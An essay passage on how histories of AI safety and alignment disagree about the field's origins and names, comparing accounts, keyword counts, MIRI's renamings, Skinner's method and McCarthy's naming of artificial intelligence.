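
The accounts also disagree about which name includes which. Roytburg and Miller treat alignment as the whole subject, with safety and ethics as two tracks within it. Navaie makes alignment a central part of safety, and Princeton CITP, announcing a talk by Ahmed, calls it a "sub-field". A history of alignment in Roytburg and Miller's sense would therefore have to include research on biased algorithms, but one in Navaie's sense could leave it out.

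### Existential safety from Turing onwards

Burden and colleagues use Critch's definition, which covers any risk from AI at least as bad as extinction, and divide the history into three eras. Until about 2000, people mostly speculated. Yudkowsky and Bostrom then began to reason more formally, treating an AI as a rational agent that chooses whatever action it expects to serve its goals best. The third era began shortly after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. The book attracted researchers and money, and large neural networks gave the researchers something to experiment on.

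Burden and colleagues tell a history of growing rigour, which depends on a speculative beginning, and they find one in Turing's admission that he had "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". But Turing was defending the idea that a machine could pass for a person in conversation, not discussing whether it would be dangerous. His remark about machines taking control would have suited their subject better, but it is not in the paper they quote.

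Their other early figures include Good, the mathematician John von Neumann, and Vernor Vinge, who warned in a 1993 essay that the singularity might mean human extinction. They leave Norbert Wiener out of their account of early ideas, although Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* credits him with raising a fundamental problem, "the dominance of the machine", in a 1960 essay.

These forerunners all wrote about machines that might outgrow human intelligence, so Burden and colleagues' history of "existential safety" is in practice a history of the fear of superintelligence, which is a narrower subject. Their forerunners do not include Cecil Maxwell, who, according to Timelines Wiki, argued in 1966 that major nations would have to hand control to "mechanical ministers" or be dominated by nations that already had. He expected this to end in a dictatorship over the whole Earth, which could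 be as bad as extinction if it were permanent. Burden and colleagues discuss misuse of AI and AI's effects on nuclear stability only in the third era, as recent additions to the field.

Burden and colleagues treat worry about AI as older than the field. They call the ideas of 1950 "purely speculative" and describe them as "nascent stirrings of the alignment problem". They are less careful about vocabulary. They write of twentieth-century thought "on the alignment problem", and say that SIAI's original mission was to build "safe advanced AI", although the institute's own word was "Friendly". They also credit the second era with "a more standardised nomenclature", but in 2014, as that era ended, Muehlhauser was asking LessWrong readers to help him replace the term "Friendly AI".

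It is admittedly unclear when SIAI, now called MIRI, turned from building advanced AI to reducing its dangers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* puts the change in 2005, two years before the official purpose changed, and gives that as the year the institute was founded. This makes sense in a history of safety, but it leaves out the five years in which the institute's declared purpose was to build advanced AI. The post is also inconsistent. It says that MIRI was founded for "agent foundations", the mathematical study of idealised reasoners, but later dates the start of that work to 2013.

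### Bostrom, Yudkowsky and their rivals

In Roytburg and Miller's simpler account, Bostrom and Yudkowsky supplied the philosophical concerns, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then "operationalized" them as a technical agenda. They connect the paper's problem of negative side effects to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, reward hacking to Yudkowsky's deceptive machines, and scalable oversight to the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence.

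They match only three of the paper's five problems. A history that starts with two philosophers doesn't easily explain the other two problems, safe exploration and distributional shift, which already had their own technical literatures. It also gives little weight to the ordinary failures that helped interest Amodei in the subject. Roytburg and Miller are right that the philosophers influenced the paper, but they describe that influence as if it were the paper's only origin.

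Roytburg and Miller also draw on Yudkowsky's late views, in which any superintelligence built by current methods would be uncontrollable and would cause human extinction. Burden and colleagues, who read his work from around 2001, find that he then seemed to think superintelligences could be controlled, "if only they can be made Friendly". He could have held both opinions, since the methods had changed by the time he condemned them. But Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, began by trying to design a superintelligence, and a reader who knew only Roytburg and Miller's account would think the field began with a warning against building one.

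Navaie's account of the field's origin omits Yudkowsky. It begins with Bostrom's work of 2011 and 2014, followed by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark in 2015 and Amodei and colleagues in 2016. All of them had university posts or worked in leading laboratories. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* came out ten years before the earliest of these works, but his own institute published it. Navaie's sequence is easier to defend as a history of how the idea became respectable than of who had it first.

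Timelines Wiki includes people who fit neither version, such as the legal scholar Richard Posner, who discussed the dangers of general AI at some length in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. He worried about machines that reconsider their goals and refuse to take orders from a less intelligent species. MIRI later judged that his analysis seemed independent of what it called "the Bostrom-Yudkowsky tradition". A history of the worry about AI needs to include Posner because his case suggests that people could arrive at it separately. A history of the movement could easily omit him, since he founded no institute and seems to have had no followers.

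MIRI helped decide which earlier writers are counted as its forerunners. Timelines Wiki takes part of its information about Posner from a 2013 MIRI blog post that listed earlier work on the subject, and it cites the same post for two books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by Blay Whitby. The list may be fair, and MIRI did acknowledge Posner's independence, but anyone who relies on such lists is partly relying on what MIRI had read and thought relevant.

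"Machine ethics" would give another starting point, and here the term was in use from the start. Timelines Wiki credits Mitchell Waldrop with introducing it in a 1987 article, where he argued that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their makers intend it. A 2005 symposium defined the field, and Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen published *Moral Machines* in 2008. These people asked how a machine could behave well, which is close to what Yudkowsky asked about Friendly AI, but the short histories that begin with Bostrom and Yudkowsky leave them out.

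### Roots in engineering and the study of technology

Bo and colleagues trace both AI safety and AI ethics to technology ethics, the social study of science and technology, and safety engineering. For safety engineering, they cite work from as early as 1984 by Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents. They say both fields took formal shape when organisations began to adopt AI systems. They also trace AI safety's early focus on alignment to Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

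The engineering ancestry fits the parts of *Concrete Problems* that the philosophers' work does not explain. Harding and Kirk-Giannini find a similar division today between people who define AI safety by catastrophic risks from future systems and people who see it as a branch of safety engineering. The first group will look for the field's founders in philosophy, while the second may find Perrow a better ancestor than Bostrom.

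But Bo and colleagues offer little evidence that AI researchers learned from these older disciplines. Their history is a short passage in a review of earlier work, supported by citations. The work they cite for technology ethics dates from 2016, the same year as *Concrete Problems*, so it can illustrate an older tradition but is too recent to be one of that paper's distant sources. To show that the field descends from these disciplines, they would need to find early AI safety researchers who had read the engineers' work or trained with them.

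Their own research cannot settle the matter, since they asked 93 experts in a survey and 17 in interviews whether studies of people, such as experiments and interviews, produce useful evidence about AI's harms. They recruited mainly through a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI. The survey's respondents averaged about four and a half years' experience, so most could not have described the mid-2010s from memory.

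Bo and colleagues are the most open about their label. They say that they themselves are grouping the two "camps" and neighbouring disciplines under the name AISE. In Collins's terms, AISE is clearly an analysts' category. They included anyone who identified as working on relevant research, and divided people into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative researchers because some would not fit under either "safety" or "ethics".

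### AI safety as an epistemic community

Ahmed and colleagues are more interested in how people come to share a set of ideas than in who had the first idea. They define an epistemic community as one with clearly defined shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Its members agree on what matters and on what counts as a good reason to believe something. They call the resulting way of working an "epistemic culture".

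They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student in the United States. She joins a student group that reads books like *Superintelligence*, finds online forums about AI and the future, and decides to work on reducing AI's risks. She takes a job at a company that builds language models and uses the same forums to find papers about making them safer. Eventually she realises that the community that shaped her career is also influencing companies, journalists and governments.

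They examine four parts of the culture, which roughly follow her path: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other, because new members write the papers and forecasts that persuade others to join. They also think money mattered. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through his FTX Future Fund, which strengthened many of the community's organisations before his exchange went bankrupt.

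A history of the community includes different people from a history of ideas. Someone who advises students to work on AI risk belongs to the community even if he has never published research. An engineer who studied safe exploration but never read the forums might not belong, although her work is about safety. Bostrom and Yudkowsky matter in this history mainly because newcomers read them, and less because they were the first to think of something.

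The starting date fits this subject less well. Ahmed and colleagues say that since the early 2000s the community has attracted people who wanted to apply effective altruism, longtermism and related ideas to AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermism gives great weight to people who will live in the distant future. But Timelines Wiki describes the effective altruism movement as still "nascent" in 2013, and SIAI's supporters in the early 2000s were closer to transhumanism. There may be continuity between those supporters and the student in the example, but her community's career advice and prizes are much more typical of the 2010s than of 2001.

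Ahmed and colleagues' paper appeared in First Monday's *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power* (2024), a special issue edited by Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the editors' argument that the "power, wealth, and ideology" of a few industrialists appear to limit what computer scientists can publish. That setting helps explain why Ahmed and colleagues pay attention to donors and influence, which Burden and colleagues mostly mention as signs of growth. It does not make Ahmed and colleagues' description wrong. They also say that they will not examine AI ethics or other parallel communities in depth.

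### Counting papers by their keywords

Dating a field by counting publications still involves judgement, because someone has to choose the search terms. Roytburg and Miller compiled keyword lists for safety and ethics by hand, using surveys of research in each. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* reports searches of the preprint server arXiv, including one for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method with a similar purpose.

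| Count | Search terms | Result | What the search would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roytburg and Miller | 114 safety and 102 ethics keywords, then a language model to remove irrelevant papers | 6,442 of 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Preprints, forum posts and everything before 2020 |
| *Genealogy*, whole field | One combined query for safety research | 351 papers in 2021; 3,813 in 2025 | Work outside arXiv, and papers that use other names |
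| *Genealogy*, RLHF | RLHF, reward models, DPO, preference optimisation | 25 in 2021; 1,777 in 2025 | Similar training methods under other names |
| *Genealogy*, interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability, sparse autoencoders, probing | 69 in 2021; 657 in 2025 | Other ways of explaining how a model works |

Roytburg and Miller's data cannot be used to test their account of the field's origins. Their criteria exclude *Concrete Problems* both because it came out in 2016 and because it was a preprint. They left out preprints partly because nobody had reviewed them and partly to avoid counting the same paper twice. Those are sensible reasons for a study of recent collaboration, but much of the early work never went to a conference. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built "their own intellectual ecosystem" outside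 academia. Roytburg and Miller's keywords, which came from surveys of the two fields, would probably also miss a paper that used only the term "Friendly AI".

They did measure how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keywords by its total number of safety and ethics keywords. A score of 1 meant pure safety, 0 meant pure ethics, and anything between meant mixed, so a paper with nine safety terms and one ethics term counted as mixed. They found 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones.

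They then reported that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. This is good evidence that the two vocabularies rarely appear in the same paper, but weaker evidence that the people are separate. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% counted as mixed, meaning they had used both vocabularies, so the 83.1% figure must depend heavily on how the calculation treats them.

The *Genealogy*'s totals show nearly elevenfold growth in four years. Some of that growth may come from authors adopting names that the search recognises. The totals also depend on the choice of search terms. The word "interpretability" matched almost all of general machine learning, so the compiler replaced it with narrower terms. Papers about RLHF stopped being mainly about safety as companies adopted the technique for their products, so the rise in their count partly reflects the technique's commercial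 success.

The compiler also recognises that a search can make old work look new. Agent foundations barely appears in arXiv searches before 2024 because, in the compiler's words, "the term is young while the direction itself is old". The compiler repeatedly warns that the post's table of events measures how much information was collected, not how much happened. This warning is needed because the table lists new organisations but no papers from 2005 to 2012, while Timelines Wiki lists two well-known publications from 2008 alone, Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* and Yudkowsky's chapter in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

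Navaie examined a small sample of alignment papers rather than counting keywords. None of the first ten cited an independent check of its main claim, though with a sample this small, the true share of papers that do could be as high as 28%. He chose the papers from RLHF, safety testing, mechanistic interpretability and robustness, but not agent foundations. Even the full study, with at least thirty papers, would therefore provide little evidence about the kind of research MIRI was doing when it adopted the word "alignment".

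A fairer count would include the old names as well as the new ones, and MIRI's reports and LessWrong posts as well as conference papers. Somebody would still have to read the results, because a search for "control problem" would return many ordinary engineering papers.

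## Is there one continuous field behind the changing names?

A field can be continuous in at least four ways, by keeping the same institutions, people, problem or methods. It often keeps some of these but not others. For example, a university department can remain the same department after replacing all its staff over forty years, and a scientist can work on one problem through five jobs.

The test needs a description of the problem that uses none of the disputed names, because otherwise the choice of name will determine the result. One such description is that people might build a machine more capable than themselves whose goals turn out badly for them. "Methods" means the kind of work people do on the problem, such as proving theorems, running experiments or lobbying governments.

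| Change of name | Institution | People | Problem | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIAI to MIRI, 2013 | Same | Same leaders | Same as in 2011, but not as in 2000 | Changed, from movement-building to technical research |
| "Friendly AI" to "control problem", 2014 | Different | Different, but they knew each other | Much the same | Philosophy and economics in place of machine design |
| "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI" at MIRI, 2014 | Same | Same | Nearly the same | Same |
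| "AI safety" in *Concrete Problems*, 2016 | Different | A few the same | Wider | Changed, to experiments on learning systems |
| "AI control" to "AI alignment", 2017 | Same blog | Same (Christiano) | Same | Same |
| "AI safety" to "AI existential safety", 2020 | Different | Some the same | Narrower | Wider, with fairness and accountability included |
| "AI safety" to "AI notkilleveryoneism", by 2023 | None of its own | Yudkowsky and others who had used the older names | Narrower | Same |
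| UK AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute, 2025 | Same | Not announced | Nearly the same | Same, with criminal misuse added |
| U.S. AI Safety Institute to CAISI, 2025 | Same parent agency | Not announced | Partly changed | Evaluations kept, services to industry added |

In 2013 MIRI kept its leaders and its stated mission but moved its effort from conferences to mathematics. The change was less abrupt than it sounds. MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute when it announced the move in December 2012, and it said then that it had already published more than thirty research papers.

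MIRI has changed at least as much at other times without changing its name. In 2024 it reversed its 2013 turn from outreach to mathematics. According to a passage quoted in the comments on *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, policy and communications would probably take priority over research from then on. One reader asked how confident the staff were that a "foundational research org" could make a difference in policy. Timelines Wiki still lists the turn to mathematics as lasting from 2013 to the present.

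The institute's aim has changed even more. On its history page, MIRI says its founders wanted to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. On the same page, it now calls for all AI development to stop until somebody has solved the alignment problem. Only one of the three breaks, in 2013, came with a change of name, so a historian who looked only at name changes would miss the other two.

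Institutional continuity is a weak test of whether the field is continuous, because an institution can survive almost any change in what it does. Someone who seems to work at MIRI wrote in a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that it "is nearly a ship of Theseus", referring to the old puzzle about a ship whose owners replaced every plank over time. The commenter explained that different people had championed different projects there, which made it hard to draw general lessons from them.

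People, rather than an institution, connect "Friendly AI" with the "AI safety" of 2016, and Christiano is the clearest case. He had spent a week working on mathematics with Yudkowsky at the November 2012 workshop, where the other two participants, according to MIRI (2013), worked at Google. One shared author is a weak connection, although Amodei and Steinhardt had also discussed strategy with MIRI.

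*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also widened the problem from a superintelligence with the wrong goals to accidents of every size. Whether this broke the field's continuity depends on the direction in which a historian traces it. The paper includes the older worry as its most extreme case, so tracing that worry forward from 2001 leads to the paper. Tracing the paper's ideas backward often leads instead to the technical literatures on safe exploration and distributional shift, which owed little to MIRI.

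Critch and Krueger narrowed the problem again in 2020 but didn't return to the older methods. What they called existential safety included research on fairness and accountability, which has little in common with MIRI's mathematics.

Two name changes passed all four tests, or nearly did, though they look the most dramatic in a keyword search. When MIRI began to write "aligned" and Christiano renamed his blog, the same people went on doing the same work on what they considered the same problem.

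### Ten titles and three searches

A historian who knows nothing about the field might try to date it by searching the titles of ten works for "Friendly AI", "AI safety" and "alignment".

| Date | Title | "Friendly AI" | "AI safety" | "alignment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | *Creating Friendly AI* | Found | | |
| 2002 | *User-agent value alignment* | | | Found |
| 2008 | *The Basic AI Drives* | | | |
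| By 2013 | *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering* | | Missed, because "AI" is spelled out | |
| March 2014 | *Why We Need Friendly AI* | Found | | |
| Summer 2014 | *Superintelligence* | | | |
| Late 2014 | *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* | | | Missed, because the word is "aligning" |
| June 2016 | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | | Found | |
| October 2020 | *The Alignment Problem* | | | Found |
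| 2025 | *What Is AI Safety?*, by Harding and Kirk-Giannini | | Found | |

Each search finds two of the ten, and each pair suggests a different history. A historian who searches for "Friendly AI" would see a field that began in 2001 and ended in 2014, the year Bostrom's book made it famous. A search for "AI safety" suggests a field that began in 2016, largely at Google, and is still active. A search for "alignment" suggests that work began with an isolated paper in 2002, stopped for eighteen years, and then suddenly resumed.

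Small changes to the search matter as much as the choice of term. Adding "aligning" brings in MIRI's research agenda and moves the revival from 2020 to 2014. Spelling out "artificial intelligence" moves the start of AI safety at least three years earlier. If the historian also searched sociology, "aligning" would turn up the unrelated 1976 work on excuses and apologies that *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* discusses.

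Searching for all three terms at once finds six of the ten works, which look much more like one continuous field running from 2001 to 2025. But this result is partly circular, because the historian has to decide that the three terms belong together before running the search. The combined search also still misses *Superintelligence*. Ten hand-picked titles can't reliably show how the field grew, either. To measure growth, the historian would need a large collection and a reason for including each item.

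Searching full texts would help, but it would introduce other errors. MIRI's January 2013 post announcing its new name contains none of the three terms, so a search would miss the field's most fully explained renaming. MIRI's history page would produce a false match, because it describes the work of 2000 to 2003 as research on "alignment". Old texts are also sometimes revised. In *When was the term "AI alignment" coined*, one participant believed that the original version of the 2014 agenda had vanished from the internet and been replaced by a 2017 rewrite. The Internet Archive has an early copy, but a historian who searched only the current version would date later wording to 2014.

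### The case for a continuous history

People who believe in one continuous field can point to someone involved in work under both the old and new names for nearly every change of name between 2013 and 2020. Yudkowsky wrote about "Friendly AI" in 2001 and defined "AI alignment" by 2017. Christiano worked with him in 2012 and helped write the 2016 paper. Krueger commented on that paper before publication and later co-wrote the paper on existential safety.

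They can also point to citations and borrowed arguments, which are better evidence than resemblance because they show what passed from one person to another. Amodei and his colleagues cited Bostrom's book, Armstrong's discussion of low-impact agents and Christiano's blog. They also included the older idea of "wireheading" under "reward hacking", and said so.

Some of those who changed names, such as MIRI in 2013 and Kyle in 2025, said the mission was unchanged. These assurances are weaker evidence of continuity, because both had people to reassure.

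Even so, the two ends may have little in common despite the overlap at every step. A chain of colleagues could connect Yudkowsky, who planned a benevolent superintelligence in 2001, with an engineer who stops a chatbot from being rude, but neither would learn much about the other's work from that connection.

### Skinner's objection

The historian Quentin Skinner made the best-known case against writing the history of an idea as if it were one thing that developed over time. In *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas* (1969), he observed that historians who look for a doctrine soon write as if its finished form "was always in some sense immanent in history". Earlier thinkers then seem to have glimpsed it, just missed it or lost sight of it.

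Skinner's example was Marsilius of Padua, a medieval writer who compared the executive role of a ruler with the legislative role of the people. Scholars argued about whether Marsilius had founded the doctrine of the separation of powers, which holds that keeping these roles apart protects political freedom. Skinner thought the debate was meaningless. Marsilius had taken his remarks from Aristotle and was not discussing political freedom. The historical argument behind the doctrine first appeared about two centuries after his death, so he could not have meant to contribute to it.

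Writers on the history of AI risk sometimes read old texts this way. Burden and colleagues write that a passage by I. J. Good "hints at the possible risks" of an ultraintelligent machine, and that a fear of machines making humans redundant is "also present" in Lukasiewicz's *The Ignorance Explosion*. Skinner would ask whether each writer could have accepted that description of what he was doing. Good probably could have, because he wrote about keeping such a machine under control. The people who told stories about the golem could not have accepted "AI safety" as a description of what they were doing, even if we see a resemblance.

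Skinner also objected to claims of influence that rest on two texts sounding alike. This matters for histories that start with Turing. In a review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist John McCarthy recalled asking on a historical panel, perhaps in 1979, who had read Turing's 1950 paper early in their work on AI. Nobody said they had. McCarthy thought the paper became well known only after an anthology reprinted it in 1956. If the founders of AI had not read it, we can't assume that people who later worried about AI got the worry from it.

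Skinner also criticized historians for attributing one consistent doctrine to an author's whole life. They called Locke a liberal because of views he held in his fifties, although he had defended a markedly authoritarian position at around thirty. Historians could make the same mistake about Yudkowsky, who set out to build a superintelligence long before he opposed building one.

Skinner denied that philosophy has any perennial problems, and he thought historians should study the people who used an idea and what they meant to do with it, rather than the idea itself. Other scholars have resisted this view. *Quentin Skinner's Revised Historical Contextualism*, for example, criticizes the later version of his theory, which he published in 2002.

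Skinner's objection is strongest against histories that begin with legends or with Turing. It is much weaker against a history that begins in 2000, because most of the main figures after that date knew or read one another, and Skinner would allow a history of people and their purposes. But it still rules out treating "alignment" as a single idea, since even Christiano and Yudkowsky meant different things by the word.

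### Names chosen for effect

Skinner knew that authors can write strategically. An abstract of *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* lists "voluntary oblique strategies" among the things historians will never uncover if they study only the texts. He also worried that later readers would take seriously jokes that contemporaries would have seen at once. A historian in 2150 could easily make this mistake with "AI notkilleveryoneism" and take it for the name of a school of philosophy.

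The difficulty is greater here because some of the names a historian would use to sort people into groups were chosen for effect. Collins wanted analysts to build their categories on those of the people they study. If those people designed a category to attract outsiders, a historian who adopts it may be repeating promotional language.

Krueger, a founding research director of the British AI Safety Institute, writes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* that his counterpart there, Yarin Gal, described himself as working on AI safety but not on AI existential safety. A broad name allowed both men to work there without settling whether they shared a purpose, and both would appear on a list of "AI safety researchers" with nothing to distinguish them. Krueger also imagines future historians trying to understand why AI ethics people took the safety people for accelerationists, who want AI to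 advance as fast as possible, while the accelerationists took the safety people for ethicists.

Skinner's own method offers a partial solution. He borrowed from the philosopher J. L. Austin the idea that saying something is also a way of doing something. "The door is open" can be an observation, an invitation or a complaint, and you can't tell which from the words alone. A historian can likewise treat "AI safety" in 2016 as an invitation to machine-learning researchers, and ask who issued it and what they hoped would happen.

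The name people chose for an audience shows what effect they wanted, but it may not show what they believed. The best check is to compare what one person told different audiences. Amodei's interview with the Future of Life Institute, in which he still stressed experiments, is better evidence of what he thought than the title of his paper. Many people left no statements to compare, so historians may have to leave open what they believed.

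### A definition that includes bias and privacy

Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose a different way of seeing one field behind the names. They distinguish a manifest concept, which people believe they are applying when they use a word, from an operative concept, which determines how they actually use it. A chess club might believe it welcomes anyone who loves the game, yet admit only strong players. Its manifest concept of a member is someone who loves chess, but its operative concept is someone who plays it well.

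They think the manifest concept of "AI safety" is often the broad one, research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. The operative concept is often narrower, covering only future catastrophes or only safety engineering, which leaves out philosophical arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the broad concept to be the one people use in practice. They think a definition should explain what unites the research that everyone already counts as AI safety, and should help reduce harm. On the first aim, they point out that experiments on robustness or on the inner workings of models use present-day systems and apply to harms of any size. They also argue that small and large harms often have the same causes. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in the text it learned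 from. An AI that permanently undermined democracy would be doing on a larger scale what misinformation researchers already study.

On this account, work on bias and privacy is continuous with work on extinction. But the definition excludes research on whether the power of AI companies is legitimate and on justice for people AI has already harmed.

The second purpose cannot help a historian, because whether a definition would reduce future harm has no bearing on who was working with whom in 2005. Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't claim that it does. They are doing conceptual engineering, the attempt to improve the concepts people use. The first purpose is closer to history, but a common cause doesn't show that the researchers studying it had a shared past, since two groups can study the same fault in the same machine and never read each other's papers.

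Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety includes Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study of how accurately commercial software classified people's gender, which they cite as research on bias. A historian who therefore wrote that Buolamwini and Gebru were doing AI safety in 2018 would be treating them as the commentators treated Marsilius. The historian could accurately say that two philosophers later proposed a definition that includes the study.

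Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that the narrow, catastrophic meaning of "AI safety" is as old as the phrase. They support this with a quotation from MIRI about "aligning future AI systems", which does not include the phrase "AI safety". They assumed that "AI safety" and "alignment" referred to the same field, so the quotation cannot show when either name came into use. They also count *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example of the broad meaning, although the paper covered only unintended harm and listed fairness as a separate concern.

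Their two concepts are more useful to a historian than their definition. A paper or press release that renames a field can change its manifest concept in a day. The operative concept changes only when people begin to hire, fund and cite differently, all of which leave dated records. When Kyle said that the British institute had always focused on security, he was in effect claiming that its operative concept had been narrower than its name. The institute's early grants and job advertisements could show whether he was right.

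### McCarthy's choice of "artificial intelligence"

The name of the parent field, artificial intelligence, was also chosen partly for effect. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 31 August 1955) suggested that ten people spend two months studying how machines might use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Some of this work could have gone under an established name, Norbert Wiener's "cybernetics".

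McCarthy wrote that one of his reasons for inventing the term "artificial intelligence" was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'". He thought that field's concentration on analogue feedback was misguided, and he wanted to avoid having to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. He gave this account in *Review of The Question of Artificial Intelligence by Bloomfield* (McCarthy, 1989), a draft of which has a file date of 30 June 1989, more than thirty years after the Dartmouth proposal.

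McCarthy had given another reason two years earlier, in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987). He recalled that he and Claude Shannon had been collecting papers for a volume called *Automata Studies*, and that Shannon insisted on a modest title that did not suggest machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, so when he named the summer project he decided "to nail the flag to the mast". He also vaguely remembered seeing or hearing the phrase "artificial intelligence" before, which is hard to reconcile with his later claim to have invented it.

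The two motives are compatible, since McCarthy said that avoiding cybernetics was only one of his reasons. In 2006, *AI Magazine* reprinted the proposal's five-page statement and short biographies of its four proposers, but left out most of the 17-page typescript. The reprinted part confirms neither motive. It doesn't mention Wiener or cybernetics, and it credits Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts with work on artificial neurons, although McCarthy later listed McCulloch with Wiener among those whose approach differed from his own. The lack of any mention of cybernetics proves little, because the missing pages might discuss it, and because people asking a foundation for money seldom explain whom they are trying to avoid. McCarthy said that his 1987 account came from memory and that a proper judgement would need a historian. Kline (2011), in *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth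 Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, has since used unpublished archives to examine how the three subjects were related.

The four tests give mixed results here too. McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", remembered no real joint work that summer, and said that people already working on AI mostly continued with their previous approaches. He considered Allen Newell the first professional in computer-based AI, and dated Newell's continuous work with Herbert Simon to 1954, before the term existed. Newell and Simon then kept calling their subject "complex information processing" for some years. A search for "artificial intelligence" in writing from those years could therefore miss their work, just as a search for "AI safety" misses Yudkowsky's early work.

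McCarthy believed that the bold name had succeeded. He recalled that when he and Minsky asked for an AI laboratory in 1958, they met enthusiasm instead of a blank stare. He also wrote that the organisations that resisted the name longest "didn't contribute much to the subject". He wrote this after his own choice of name had won, and it fits poorly with his praise for Newell and Simon.

A passage in *On AI vs/as cybernetics*, apparently by the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan, links Wiener's programme to statistics, pattern recognition and control theory, and McCarthy's to logic. The writer says that Wiener's programme now dominates "under the banner of McCarthy's terminology". Alignment researchers have also claimed Wiener as a forerunner, although McCarthy wanted to avoid him.

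McCarthy's name, "artificial intelligence", was ambitious, while the names for AI risk have mostly moved towards modesty. MIRI wanted a name that revealed little, and *Concrete Problems* made an alarming subject sound like ordinary engineering. But McCarthy's example shows that a field can have a history even if its name was chosen strategically. Historians of AI can include both Wiener's followers and Newell and Simon, as long as they say that some of these people rejected the label or had never heard of it.

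### Rules for a historian

In his review, McCarthy mostly complains that the book's contributors ignored documents and did not talk to people who were still alive. He recommended Herbert Stoyan's history of the programming language LISP as a model. Stoyan wrote to everyone involved, collected their papers and checked their memories against the papers. He came to know more about LISP's early years than any individual participant. Several of the following rules adapt Stoyan's practice and McCarthy's advice to AI risk.

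- Date every label. Record who first used it and when, and mark the places where a later writer has supplied it. MIRI's history page does this for "alignment".
- Trace the problem separately from its names. Write a description that contains none of them, and ask of each text whether its author could have accepted it.
- Read the earliest surviving version of a document. Institutes reissue papers under new titles and new letterheads, and workshops acquire names that nobody used when they took place.
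- Look for papers that nobody wrote for the public. McCarthy suggested old grant proposals, funders' memoranda, referees' reports and, in the United States, freedom-of-information requests. For AI risk, the most useful would be MIRI's market research, the early drafts of *Concrete Problems*, Russell's possible 2014 email about "alignment" and the Commerce Department's correspondence about CAISI.
- Claim influence only where there is a citation, a meeting or a letter. McCarthy thought that a diligent historian could check which papers people had actually referred to.
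- Keep the date of a change of name separate from the date of a change in the work. At MIRI the work changed in 2013 and again in 2024, but only the first change came with a new name.
- Count under several names, then read what the search returns. McCarthy proposed classifying doctoral theses and conference papers by approach and counting those. This is slow, but it depends on what the work was about and much less on what its author called it.
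- Include the also-rans, as McCarthy called people whose ideas failed or who dropped out. A history that follows only institutions and their names will leave out people like Richard Posner.
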